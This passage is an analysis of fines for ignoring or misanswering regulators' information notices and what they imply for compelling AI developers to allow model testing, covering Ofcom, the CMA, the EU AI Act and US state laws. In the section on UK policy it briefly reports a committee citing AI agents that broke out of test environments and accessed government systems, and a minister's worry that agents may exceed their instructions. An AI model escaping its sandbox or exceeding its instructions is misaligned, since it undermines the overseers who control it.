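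The Online Safety Act sets the same maximum fine for information failures as for other breaches, but Ofcom has usually set the information fine at about a twentieth of the other fine. A company that expected this ratio would save money by withholding a decisive document unless Ofcom had at least a 95 percent chance of proving the breach without it. The incentive to withhold is slightly weaker under the CMA's ceilings of 1 percent for information failures and 10 percent for other breaches, where the break-even point is 90 percent.

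This may not have mattered for pornography sites, because anyone who visits one can see whether it asks for proof of age. Ofcom hardly needed the company's help to prove the main breach, so the company's silence did little to hinder the case. Ofcom might well impose a much larger information fine where the breach could not be seen from outside, but it did not do so in any decision in the table.

Kick Online Entertainment's case is closer to that situation. *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026) reports that Ofcom ordered the company to provide a full list of the pornographic sites it operates or pay a penalty of £200 a day. The company is presumably the only reliable source for such a list, and each extra site on it might lead to further fines. Ofcom had already fined the company £800,000 for not having age checks. At £200 a day, the penalty for withholding the list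 would take about 11 years to reach that sum.

### Paying more for a late answer than for none

Youngtek's fine is hard to reconcile with the others. Ofcom (2026) fined it £100,000 even though it eventually supplied the information, whereas 8579 LLC had still not answered when Ofcom fined it £50,000. Even with 60 days of daily penalties, 8579 LLC would owe £65,000, which is £35,000 less than Youngtek's fine.

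There may be a good reason for this, such as Youngtek being a bigger business or having caused a longer delay, but Ofcom's announcement did not explain the amount. A company comparing the published fines could still easily conclude that answering late does little to reduce a fine. Itai Tech is evidence against that conclusion, since it also answered after the deadline and paid £5,000, the smallest sum in the table.

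Ofcom (2026) fined the provider of fapello.com £30,000 for failing to respond, after the provider had blocked visitors from the UK. Blocking them ends the harm to UK users but does not give Ofcom the missing information. A small site loses little by leaving the UK market. A frontier developer would lose much more, though some might consider leaving if the alternative was to hand over a model.

### The latest cases

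Ofcom announced another four fines against pornography companies on 30 November 2026, according to Ferguson's *Ofcom issues a further £875,000 of fines to four porn companies* (2026). CaraComp's *Age Verification Laws* (2026) names the companies as Web Prime, Porntrex, Cyberitic and ZD Media, and says they were fined for failing to check that visitors were adults. It lists Web Prime's fine as the largest, at £400,000.

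Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications expanded investigation into Cyberitic's compliance* records that Cyberitic, one of the four, had also failed to respond to a notice of 10 September 2025, and that Ofcom widened its investigation to cover this ten weeks later. CaraComp does not mention a separate penalty for the unanswered notice. Ofcom also widened its investigations into Reply Buzzer in May 2026 and the provider of kemono.cr in July to examine their responses to notices.

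Two telecoms cases may be more useful precedents for a large company. On 23 June 2026 Ofcom sent notices to the network operators Zayo and Tata Communications, asking what they were doing to meet their network security duties. It opened investigations on 10 August. Jackson (2026) reports in *Ofcom Probe Zayo Group and Tata Comms UK Over Info. Request Failures* that Ofcom suspected both companies of giving incomplete or inaccurate answers, and Zayo of also answering late. Jackson expected decisions around the end of 2026 or in 2027, and noted that such cases often end in modest fines and an order to improve internal processes.

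A notice about network security resembles a notice about an AI model's safeguards because in both the regulator asks a company to describe precautions that outsiders cannot see, and the company itself may not have a complete account of them. In the Zayo and Tata cases, Ofcom became suspicious within seven weeks of sending the notices, which suggests it can spot some defective answers quickly, even on technical subjects.

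### Misleading answers to the European Commission

The largest fine in the table concerned Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014. The European Commission wanted to know whether Facebook could combine the two services' data. Facebook said twice, in its merger notification form and in reply to a question, that it could not reliably match people's Facebook and WhatsApp accounts automatically. The Commission then approved the deal.

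In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that this matching had already been technically possible in 2014, and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million.

EU merger law caps such fines at 1 percent of turnover, the same percentage that now applies to the CMA's notices. The Commission treated the two false statements as separate infringements, so Facebook could have paid up to about €500 million. It paid roughly 0.4 percent of its 2016 revenue. The Commission reduced the fine because Facebook cooperated and admitted the infringements.

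The Commission did not reopen its approval of the merger, because it had already concluded that the deal would be acceptable even if Facebook could match the accounts. Facebook therefore paid €110 million for statements that had not changed the result. This supports the CMA's position that a company can't excuse a false or late answer by showing that the information turned out not to matter.

In January 2017, General Electric notified the European Commission that it was buying LM Wind, which makes turbine blades. It said that it was not developing an offshore turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model, but a third party's evidence showed that it was already offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine. General Electric withdrew the notification and filed a corrected one 11 days later, and the Commission cleared the deal in March. In April 2019, the Commission fined General Electric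 €52 million, about 0.05 percent of its annual revenue, for the incorrect statement.

The company corrected that false answer within a few weeks, before the Commission made its decision. The Commission still considered the false answer serious, partly because it was also using the information to assess a merger between Siemens and Gamesa, two of General Electric's competitors. One company's answer about its future products can affect a regulator's view of a whole market. An AI regulator would depend on accurate answers in the same way if it used one developer's test results to judge what other models were likely to do.

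### The data protection regulator's unused power

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, seems never to have fined anyone simply for ignoring an information notice. It has been able to do so since 2018. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the same as for the most serious breaches of data protection law.

Doorstep Dispensaree, a pharmacy that supplied care homes, refused to answer an information notice from the Information Commissioner's Office in 2018, arguing that its answers might incriminate it in a separate criminal investigation. A tribunal dismissed its appeal. The regulator then fined it £275,000 in 2019 for leaving patients' records in unlocked containers, not for refusing to answer, and another tribunal later reduced the fine to £92,000.

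The regulator may have had little need to impose this fine, because it can ask a court to order a company to answer, and ignoring a court order is riskier than ignoring a letter from the regulator. But since nobody has ever paid the fine, companies have very little idea how much they would have to pay for refusing, however high the maximum.

### Large companies beside small ones

Ofcom has so far mostly fined small companies under the Online Safety Act. It told a House of Lords committee in October 2026 that it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million, and that much of its early work had concerned smaller services, nearly all of them overseas. In an earlier reply to a freedom of information request, Ofcom said it had fined nine companies based abroad, or of unstated location, a total of £6.1 million up to June 2026, excluding daily penalties. The lump-sum fines for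 information failures under the Act in the table above add up to £305,000, about 4 percent of the October total.

Large companies have paid much larger fines, but not a larger share of their turnover. Excluding Amazon, whose fines the old cap limited, the largest companies paid between 0.05 and 0.4 percent of their annual revenue, while Euro Car Parks paid 0.75 percent of its parent's turnover. At the large companies' rates, the company with $50 billion of revenue would pay roughly $24 million to $220 million, or between four hours' and a day and a half's revenue.

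The upper figure comes from one case in which the Commission counted two infringements, yet it is still less than half the 1 percent that the CMA could impose for a single unanswered notice. So although regulators have imposed eight- and nine-figure fines for information failures, none has yet tested how close to a turnover-based ceiling it can go when fining a very large company.

### Silence beside false answers

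The fines in the table for false answers start at £1.05 million, while most of those for ignoring a notice are £50,000 or less. This difference may reflect the size of the companies rather than harsher treatment of false answers, because the companies that gave false answers were mostly large and those that ignored notices were mostly small.

Facebook and General Electric, both very large companies, probably offer the best comparison. Facebook paid £50 million for openly withholding reports about Giphy, and General Electric paid €52 million for giving a false answer about its turbine. As a share of turnover, Facebook's fine was nearly twice as large, but its refusal was deliberate and lasted much longer. Two cases from different legal systems are not conclusive, but they do not suggest that regulators fine companies much more for giving false information than for withholding it.

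They would have reason to, because false answers are harder to find. The record contains only those that somebody noticed. Facebook's false statement about WhatsApp came to light only when WhatsApp announced a new policy two years later. A third party exposed General Electric's false answer, while TikTok and Fenix reported their own. Amazon's missing emails surfaced after investigators, who already had reason to doubt its answer, questioned it repeatedly.

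General Electric's customers knew about its turbine because the company was trying to sell it to them. The developer of an unreleased AI model would have no such customers, so the regulator would depend on employees, leaked documents or its own tests to learn about the model.

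## From missed deadline to payment

A company that ignores an information notice has several months before it owes any money, and an appeal can add many more. The dates are easiest to follow for 4chan, which Ofcom fined in October 2025, and Euro Car Parks, which the CMA fined that December.

| Stage | 4chan (Ofcom) | Euro Car Parks (CMA) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to deadline | 15 days | 41 days |
| Deadline to provisional notice | 105 days | 46 days |
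| Provisional notice to final decision | 62 days | 51 days |
| Notice to final decision, in total | 182 days | 138 days |
| Final decision to payment | no payment reported | suspended by an appeal |

### From notice to decision

According to Ofcom's *Provisional Decision* (2025), Ofcom emailed 4chan on 27 March 2025 to offer a meeting and say that a formal notice was coming. It sent the notice on 14 April, followed up on 30 April, the day after the deadline, and opened an investigation on 10 June. Six days later, it sent a second notice to request the revenue figures it needed to calculate a fine.

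Ofcom also had trouble reaching the company. 4chan's website gave only three email addresses, for advertising, press and business enquiries. On 9 July, 86 days after the first notice, Ofcom wrote to 4chan's registered agent in Delaware, a firm that accepts legal documents on its behalf. The agent replied that it had forwarded the email, but 4chan still did not respond.

A developer with a London office would be much easier to find. Ofcom might not need to ask for its revenue figures either. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety group, told a House of Lords committee that Ofcom already had the big companies' qualifying revenue figures from setting its fees.

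A large company would probably take longer over the next stage, though. Under Ofcom's *Online Safety Enforcement Guidance* (2024), a company normally gets at least 20 working days to respond to a provisional notice in writing. It can then have a hearing, which Ofcom aims to hold 10 to 20 working days later. Those two steps take six to eight weeks, after which a senior official who took no part in the investigation makes the final decision. If new evidence materially changes Ofcom's findings, Ofcom has to withdraw the notice and, to continue, issue another and let the company respond again.

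Ofcom can shorten the process if an unanswered notice is holding up an investigation or a continuing breach is causing significant harm. It sent 4chan another provisional notice on 12 February 2026, this time about the site's safety duties, and allowed only 10 working days for a response (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications (Ofcom) issued a provisional notice of contravention to 4chan*, 2026). Ofcom issued its final decision 35 days later, on 19 March.

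If a company has sent no answer, there is little to investigate, and Ofcom's guidance allows it to issue a provisional notice at the same time as it opens a case. In theory, Ofcom could go from information notice to fine in about six weeks, with 15 days for the answer, a provisional notice the next day, two weeks for the company's response and two more for the decision. A case over a partial or misleading answer would take longer, because Ofcom would first have to work out what was missing.

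The CMA was quicker with Euro Car Parks mainly because it took less than half as long to issue a provisional notice. The company made its written case 16 days after that notice and its oral case a week later, and the CMA decided on the fine four weeks after that.

### The pace of AI releases

Leading AI developers now release a new or upgraded model every few months. Suppose a developer does so every four months, and a regulator sends it a notice about a model on the day of its release. If the regulator took as long as the CMA did with Euro Car Parks, it would impose the fine about two weeks after the next model came out. If it took as long as Ofcom did with 4chan, it would impose the fine about two months after the next model came out.

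A regulator that wanted to examine a model before release would have even less time. If the developer planned to release the model six weeks after finishing it, the regulator could not impose a fine until release day, even on the fastest timetable above.

The information might still be useful after that, because successive models often share training methods and safeguards. But a fine doesn't guarantee that the regulator will get it. 4chan still hadn't answered when its daily penalty ran out on 12 December 2025. In March 2026, Ofcom ordered the company to carry out by 2 April the risk assessment it had first asked to see almost a year earlier.

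The next step can be slow even after a company answers. Jervis reported on the CMA's investigation of Euro Car Parks in *UK Car park firm fined drivers queuing for petrol* on 17 July 2026, almost a year after the original notice. The company's delay accounts for only three months of that time.

### Who hears an appeal

A company can appeal against an Online Safety Act fine to the Upper Tribunal, a senior court that mostly reviews decisions by lower tribunals and public bodies. Ofcom expects the tribunal's Administrative Appeals Chamber to hear these cases, according to a consultation by the Tribunal Procedure Committee, which writes the tribunal's rules.

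Under section 168 of the Online Safety Act 2023, the tribunal applies the same principles as the High Court in a judicial review. Broadly, it asks whether Ofcom acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, not whether it would have chosen a smaller fine itself. The tribunal can dismiss the appeal or quash the decision, but if it quashes the decision, it must send the case back to Ofcom. A company could therefore win its appeal and still receive a similar fine a few months later.

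The law firm Baker McKenzie calls this a high bar but does not regard such challenges as futile. Some cases depend on what the Act means, and a court is less likely to defer to the regulator on that question. A decision may also cost a company so much that an appeal is worthwhile even if it will probably fail.

Section 168 covers Ofcom's final decisions but not information notices. A company that considers a notice unlawful must either seek judicial review in the High Court, as Meta, TikTok and X did, or refuse to answer and presumably make the same argument when Ofcom fines it.

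A company has 28 days to appeal to the High Court against a CMA fine for ignoring a consumer notice. It can argue that the CMA got the facts or the law wrong, that the amount is unreasonable, or that the decision was unreasonable or wrong for any other reason. Mrs Justice Eady (2026) noted in *Euro Car Parks Limited v Competition & Markets Authority* that the court can quash, vary or uphold the CMA's decision. The court can therefore change the amount itself, which the Upper Tribunal cannot do in an Ofcom case. Appeals against fines in competition, merger and digital markets cases go to the Competition Appeal Tribunal instead.

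### Payment during an appeal

Appealing against a CMA consumer fine normally suspends the duty to pay, as it did for Euro Car Parks. The company filed its appeal on 6 January 2026, the last day of the 28-day period and the day before the fine was due.

A company can benefit from having its fine suspended during an appeal. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a company that owed $375 million would gain about $19 million for each year it kept the money, which would probably pay for the appeal. The CMA can charge interest on an overdue fine, but a suspended fine does not seem to count as overdue. The main risk to the company is the daily penalty, which appears to keep growing during an appeal in digital markets cases.

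The Online Safety Act 2023 suspends some duties while a company appeals against being placed in a register category that carries extra obligations, but section 168, which covers appeals against fines, has no similar clause. A company appealing against an Ofcom fine would apparently have to pay it before the appeal is decided, and any daily penalty would continue, unless Ofcom or the tribunal agreed to wait. An appeal against a CMA fine looks more useful to a company that mainly wants to delay payment.

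Losing an appeal against Ofcom should be cheap, however. Under the tribunal's usual rule, a party pays the other side's legal costs only if it has behaved unreasonably. Ofcom wanted the winning side to be able to recover its costs, and the Tribunal Procedure Committee at first favoured dropping the rule. The trade body techUK, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Wikimedia Foundation objected. In August 2026, the committee's *Reply to Consultation on possible amendments to the Tribunal Procedure (Upper Tribunal)* (2026) confirmed that the rule would stay, because Ofcom can cover its legal costs from the fees it charges regulated companies.

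The objectors feared that the risk of paying Ofcom's costs would deter charities and small businesses from appealing. But the rule also protects the largest companies, so a developer that appealed and lost would normally pay only its own lawyers, while the whole regulated industry would share Ofcom's costs.

The Tribunal Procedure Committee also decided to give outside parties, such as campaign groups, three months to ask for permission to appeal, rather than the one month Ofcom had suggested.

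A company can delay publicity as well as payment. Euro Car Parks complained about its fine to the CMA's complaints adjudicator and then its general counsel, and the CMA agreed not to publish the decision until it had dealt with the complaints. The company then asked the High Court to stop the CMA from naming it, because its managing director feared threats to her family. Eady explained that courts block publication of a public body's decisions only in exceptional circumstances, and that the public has as much right to know about a decision that is later overturned as about one that is upheld. The CMA named the company on 13 February 2026, 65 days after imposing the fine.

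### Collecting the money

On 6 October 2026, Griffiths wrote to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee about unpaid fines. By then, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Online Safety Act, totalling more than £7 million. It had received £135,000, less than 2 percent of the total, and only two of the providers had paid. Some fines were recent, so a few may not yet have been due.

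If a company with UK assets does not pay, Ofcom can get a court judgment for the debt and then send bailiffs to seize property. Griffiths called this "relatively straightforward" and noted that the biggest technology companies typically have assets in the UK. The CMA can also recover its fines as civil debts.

Recovering money from a company with no UK assets is much harder. Ofcom often has to work with foreign law enforcement agencies and private specialists to find people and property to pursue. Some providers have tried to avoid enforcement by incorporating in places where the company register reveals little about them. Even if Ofcom finds the assets, a local court may not recognise the UK judgment. American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' fines, which would matter if a US developer kept nearly all its property at home.

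Ofcom can make other companies in a group jointly liable, which can help if one of them is in the UK. But according to Ofcom's guidance, a provider's subsidiary or sister company can be liable only if its actions contributed to the breach. A developer's UK sales office might escape liability if executives in California decided to ignore the notice without involving it. If the US parent owed the fine, though, a UK court could presumably still reach its shares in the UK subsidiary.

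The CMA transfers the penalties it collects to the Treasury, and Ofcom also passes on its fines, so neither regulator makes money from them. This removes any temptation to fine companies for profit, but it also means Ofcom gets no financial return from an expensive search for foreign assets. Griffiths said Ofcom had nevertheless started work on recovering fines from every company that had missed its payment deadline.

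### Business disruption measures

Ofcom can also ask a court for a business disruption measure, which requires other businesses to stop supporting a regulated service in the UK. A service restriction order applies to businesses such as payment processors and advertising networks. An access restriction order requires internet providers or app stores to block the service, and Ofcom can seek one only if cutting off payments or advertising would not be enough to prevent significant harm. The court can make an interim version of either order if a breach is likely and the harm is too serious to wait for proof.

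Ofcom can apply for an order before finishing its own investigation, but it does not expect to use these orders routinely. In January 2026 Ofcom told the provider of an online suicide forum that it was prepared to seek one if the provider did not address its concerns.

Failing to answer an information notice is one of the breaches that can lead to such an order, so Ofcom could in principle ask a court to cut off a chatbot covered by the Act if its provider refused to answer. But Ofcom would have to consider how much harm the refusal was causing, which might be hard to show without the missing information. The court would also take into account the people and businesses in the UK that used the chatbot.

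A company's failure to pay a fine is not by itself enough for an order. In the letter to the Lords committee, Ofcom suggested changing this, along with several other parts of the law:

- A court could make an order against a company solely because it had not paid a fine.
- Ofcom would no longer have to show that a breach was continuing, so it could act against a site that had blocked UK visitors but could easily let them back in.
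- Ofcom could get an interim order in an urgent case if it had grounds to suspect a breach and there was a risk of serious harm to the public interest. At present it has to show that a breach is likely, which takes nearly as much evidence as a full order.
- The law would state clearly that an order can be extended to copies of a blocked site without another court hearing.
- Ofcom could itself require a provider to take temporary action in an urgent case, subject to safeguards, because going to court is slow.

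The change on unpaid fines would close a gap that Youngtek's case illustrates. The company has introduced age checks, but it cannot have paid its £600,000 in fines in full by October, since Ofcom had received only £135,000 from all companies by then. It may have had a good reason, such as an appeal. But if it simply refused to pay, Ofcom could not seek an order against it, because it was no longer breaking its safety duties.

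The proposed power to require temporary action would be faster than any court order, but Ofcom suggested it for urgent risks of harm, not for missing information. To examine an AI model before release, a regulator would need a power that applied before anyone had shown the model to be dangerous.

### Small sites and large developers

Ofcom's low collection rate is weak evidence about how a frontier developer would behave. Many of the small overseas companies it has fined probably have no UK staff or property and little to lose by leaving the UK market. Ignoring even a small fine may be the cheapest choice for such a company.

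A large developer is in a very different position. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. These companies sell to British businesses, which would hesitate to rely on a supplier that was defying a court judgment. Ofcom expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, and to have UK assets it can pursue if they don't.

That expectation is reasonable, but Ofcom has not yet tested it with a very large fine under the Online Safety Act. TikTok and the provider of OnlyFans both settled with Ofcom over inaccurate answers, but each paid less than £2 million. A developer facing a fine of several hundred million pounds would have much more reason to contest it.

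A frontier AI developer would probably fight a penalty in court. Meta is already challenging how Ofcom calculates maximum fines, and Microsoft's dispute over its 2008 EU penalty lasted more than four years. 4chan and the forum Kiwi Farms have sued Ofcom in a US federal court, and Ofcom has refused to disclose what the case is costing it. An American developer could bring a similar case and would have far more money to spend on it.

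The small sites may be a better guide to developers with no UK presence. A foreign company that publishes its model for anyone to download might have no British office, bank account or paying customers. Ofcom would then have the same difficulty collecting a fine as it has had with the pornography sites, and blocking the developer's website would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

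## Penalties in AI law for refusing information or model access

The European Commission can fine an AI developer for refusing to let its officials test a model. No UK regulator has a general power of this kind, and neither California nor New York has one, although both states have passed laws on frontier AI. The nearest UK measure is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still going through Parliament in early December 2026. It would raise the maximum fines for a wide range of companies, but it would cover only some AI developers, mostly for reasons that have little to do with their models.

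### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require some digital companies and operators of essential services, such as electricity, water and healthcare, to protect their computer systems. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the government introduced the bill on 12 November 2025 and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026. The Lords then amended it. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that MPs considered those amendments on 24 November and that the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December.

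The regulators that enforce the 2018 regulations can already send information notices, but they can fine no more than £17 million for any breach. As introduced, the bill would replace this limit with two caps based on turnover. The higher cap would be the greater of £17 million and 4 percent of worldwide turnover. The standard cap, for less serious failures, would be the greater of £10 million and 2 percent. For the company with $50 billion of revenue, the highest possible fine would rise from about $23 million to $2 billion. The standard maximum would be $1 billion, twice what the CMA could impose as a lump sum for an unanswered notice. Parliament could still change these figures before the bill becomes law.

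The bill would also let ministers give companies directions to protect national security. In April 2025, the government proposed fines of up to £100,000 a day for companies that failed to act on such a direction. The $50 billion company takes in that much in about 84 seconds. The CMA's maximum daily penalty for the same company would be roughly 50 times as large.

Much of the bill concerns information that companies must report without being asked. A regulated company would have to tell its regulator about a significant incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and send a fuller report within 72 hours, even if the incident had not yet disrupted its service. These deadlines are far shorter than the 41 days Euro Car Parks had to answer the CMA, but the regulator may never learn of an incident that a company conceals.

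### The clause on AI agents

On 12 October 2026, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the government would consider how the bill could better protect essential services against emerging threats. In the statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said that ministers could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. He was particularly concerned that agents, AI systems that can carry out tasks on their own, might behave unexpectedly or go beyond their instructions.

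The government tabled a new clause a week later, and the Lords agreed it on 26 October. The clause would let ministers make regulations providing for inspections, tests and fines. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the stated aim is to understand how cyber security incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring. The government has promised to consult industry on the regulations. Until ministers make them, the clause places no duty on anyone, and a company cannot work out the penalty for refusing an inspection.

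Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion over companies anywhere in the world. Smith also objects that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little more than a day to examine it. The objection about timing is fair for a power to inspect and fine companies, especially since the details will come later in regulations, which Parliament can normally accept or reject but not amend.

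Others think the bill is too narrow. In November, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee urged ministers to widen the scope of cyber security regulation (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The government has defended the narrow scope as deliberate. In a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, the minister told MPs that the government regulates "only where we must" and described the rules as a targeted way to protect essential services.

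### Whether a model developer would be covered

The powers in the AI clause apply only to organisations that the cyber regime regulates, and building a frontier model does not by itself bring a company into that regime. A developer could still be regulated for other reasons. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that the bill covers companies that provide relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established.

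The 2018 regulations already cover some developers, such as Google and Microsoft, because they sell cloud computing. The bill would add data centres above a certain size and companies that manage other organisations' IT systems. A developer that ran its own large data centre in the UK might therefore have to answer a regulator's questions about it. Those questions would mainly concern the data centre's security and reliability, though, and the regulator might struggle to justify asking what an unreleased model could do.

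Smith worries that the bill could cover AI developers through its power to designate "critical suppliers". If an energy company uses an AI model, Smith argues, the model's developer could be designated as one. As introduced, the bill lets a regulator designate a supplier only if it supplies a regulated company directly and an incident affecting its systems could disrupt an essential service. The disruption must also be likely to significantly affect the economy or daily life.

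A developer whose agents ran part of an energy company's electricity network could well meet this test, but one that supplied the company with a chatbot for drafting emails probably would not. Smith suggests that the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could also be covered. That seems doubtful under the original test, because such a developer may have no direct dealings with the energy company.

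A model developer can fall within the bill, but only if it runs a regulated service or supplies something that such a service depends on. This excludes a model that nobody has yet bought, because no essential service can depend on it. Outside testing could do the most good during this period, when the developer has finished training the model and is deciding whether to release it.

A developer might also worry about where its information would end up. Telecompaper reports that the government has promised to restrict international sharing of information under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The information could still go to up to 35 other governments. A developer asked to reveal how its safeguards work could reasonably want tighter limits, and without them it would have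 a more defensible reason to refuse.

### The committee's gaps and the government's answer

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on AI safety on 18 November 2026, while the bill was between the two Houses. It identified ten gaps in UK law, including the lack of statutory powers for model access. Others concern independent checks on developers' safety claims, safety evidence before release, controls on developers' internal use of models, and incident reporting. The committee pointed to recent cases in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

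The ten gaps include a "power to stop" but not fines. If this power let a regulator hold up a release until it had the evidence it needed, a developer that refused to answer would delay its own product, much as a merging company can delay its own deal. The delay could worry a developer more than a fine would.

The government's position has become firmer over the autumn. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 6 December, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new AI law in a BBC interview, saying that no country could pass one on its own. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also thought making independent testing before release a legal duty would be counter-productive.

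This does not quite contradict the AI clause in the cyber bill, because Reynolds was talking about a duty on every frontier developer, while the clause deals with incidents and with organisations that matter to essential services. But the government has now accepted that compulsory inspection and testing can be justified for some uses of AI, which makes it harder to argue that compulsion is wrong in principle.

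Reynolds mainly argued that if Britain passed a law and then lost access to the best models, it would have nobody to regulate. Constantin reports that officials also fear a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American tools. That access is valuable because the government would want to know as early as possible about results like AISI's finding that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours.

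Smith cites some evidence for the wider worry from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 percent in the EU. These figures only modestly support Reynolds's view. The UK has no general AI law, so something else must explain its 7 percent, perhaps data protection rules or a decision to launch in the largest market first. The EU has one of the world's most extensive AI laws, and its figure is only four percentage points higher. But the Commission has only recently been able to fine model developers, so the study may be weak evidence of how they respond to that threat.

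Voluntary access is also less safe than the argument implies, because the White House made its request in September even though Britain had passed no law to provoke it. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is true, but it helps only if developers want to sell here enough to accept those terms. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, has taken a position somewhere between the two. She called for testing before release to become the norm, but reports of her speech do not mention any call to fine those who refuse.

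### The EU AI Act

Unlike UK law, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a power to penalise AI developers for refusing to provide information or model access. The Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can perform many different tasks, and places extra duties on the most capable ones. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

The Commission would normally begin by requesting information under Article 91, which lets it demand the technical documentation that the Act requires a developer to keep, and anything else it needs to check whether the developer is complying. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, much as Ofcom sends a draft notice. In its formal request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

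If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92. It can also test the most capable models to investigate whether they pose a serious risk across the EU, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In both cases it must first consult a board of national representatives. It can then demand access through the interface customers use or by deeper technical means, including access to the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to run the tests.

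Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose it if the developer has intentionally or negligently done any of the following:

- broken the Act's rules on general-purpose models
- ignored a request for information, or answered it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- refused to give access to a model for an evaluation
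- failed to carry out a measure that the Commission required

For the $50 billion company, 3 percent is $1.5 billion. As in the Online Safety Act, the maximum penalty for withholding evidence is as high as the maximum for the breach the evidence might reveal.

The fine would probably be much lower. Facebook's fine over WhatsApp was 22 percent of the maximum. At that rate, the company with $50 billion in annual revenue would owe about $330 million, or a little over two days' revenue. The Commission has to consider how serious the failure was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer has made under the EU's code of practice for these models. The developer can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings and can then ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, although the court can also increase it.

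The Commission's powers to demand information, test models and impose these fines took effect on 2 August 2026. By 5 December they had been in force for 125 days, less time than the CMA took to fine Euro Car Parks for a far simpler failure. A first fine for refusing access to a model probably won't come soon. Developers that put a model on the EU market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to make it comply with the Act.

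### Two weaknesses in the EU's penalty

Article 101 does not provide for daily penalties, which is surprising given the Commission's apparent success with them against Qualcomm. The AI Act's maximum lump sum partly makes up for this, since it equals what the $50 billion company would owe after 219 days at the CMA's maximum daily rate. But once a developer had paid, it could keep refusing at no further cost until the Commission repeated the procedure.

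The Commission has a stronger threat under Article 93, which lets it require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Losing the whole EU market could cost the developer far more than $1.5 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a model's risks, but only if an evaluation has already raised serious and well-supported concerns. A developer can block such an order by refusing the evaluation. The Commission would then have to decide whether the refusal alone justified withdrawing a model that many European businesses might be using.

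The Act is also weak before a model's release, because its duties mainly apply to developers that place a model on the EU market. A developer has to notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold for the stricter rules, which can happen before release, so the AI Office may know that a powerful model is coming. It is much less clear whether the Office could demand to test a model that the developer had not yet offered to anyone in the EU, and a developer with something to hide would probably contest such a demand.

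The EU's penalty is also easier to enforce than a British one would be, because the EU market is larger. Suppose the $50 billion company earns 20 percent of its revenue in the EU and 5 percent in the UK. A fine of $1.5 billion would be 15 percent of a year's EU revenue, but 60 percent of a year's UK revenue. If the UK adopted the same maximum, the company would have much more reason to consider leaving the UK than the EU. Reynolds has a point here, although the figures assume the maximum fine, and a company that left to avoid it would also lose its UK sales in every later year.

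### California and New York

The two best-known American state laws on frontier AI set much lower maximum penalties and mainly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If a developer fails to do so, or makes materially false statements about these risks, the state's attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

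New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties are similar, but developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the legislature cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

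Neither state's law lets it order a developer to hand over a model for testing, so a developer that refused would owe no penalty under either law. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. California could seek a separate penalty for each violation, but it would need 1,500 violations at $1 million each to match the EU's maximum fine for a single refusal by that company.

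| Law | Maximum penalty | For the $50 billion company | Does it penalise refusing a model test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK cyber bill, as introduced | £10 million or 2 percent of turnover; £17 million or 4 percent for more serious failures | $1 billion or $2 billion | Possibly, for regulated companies, under future regulations |
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover | $1.5 billion | Yes |
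| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | No |

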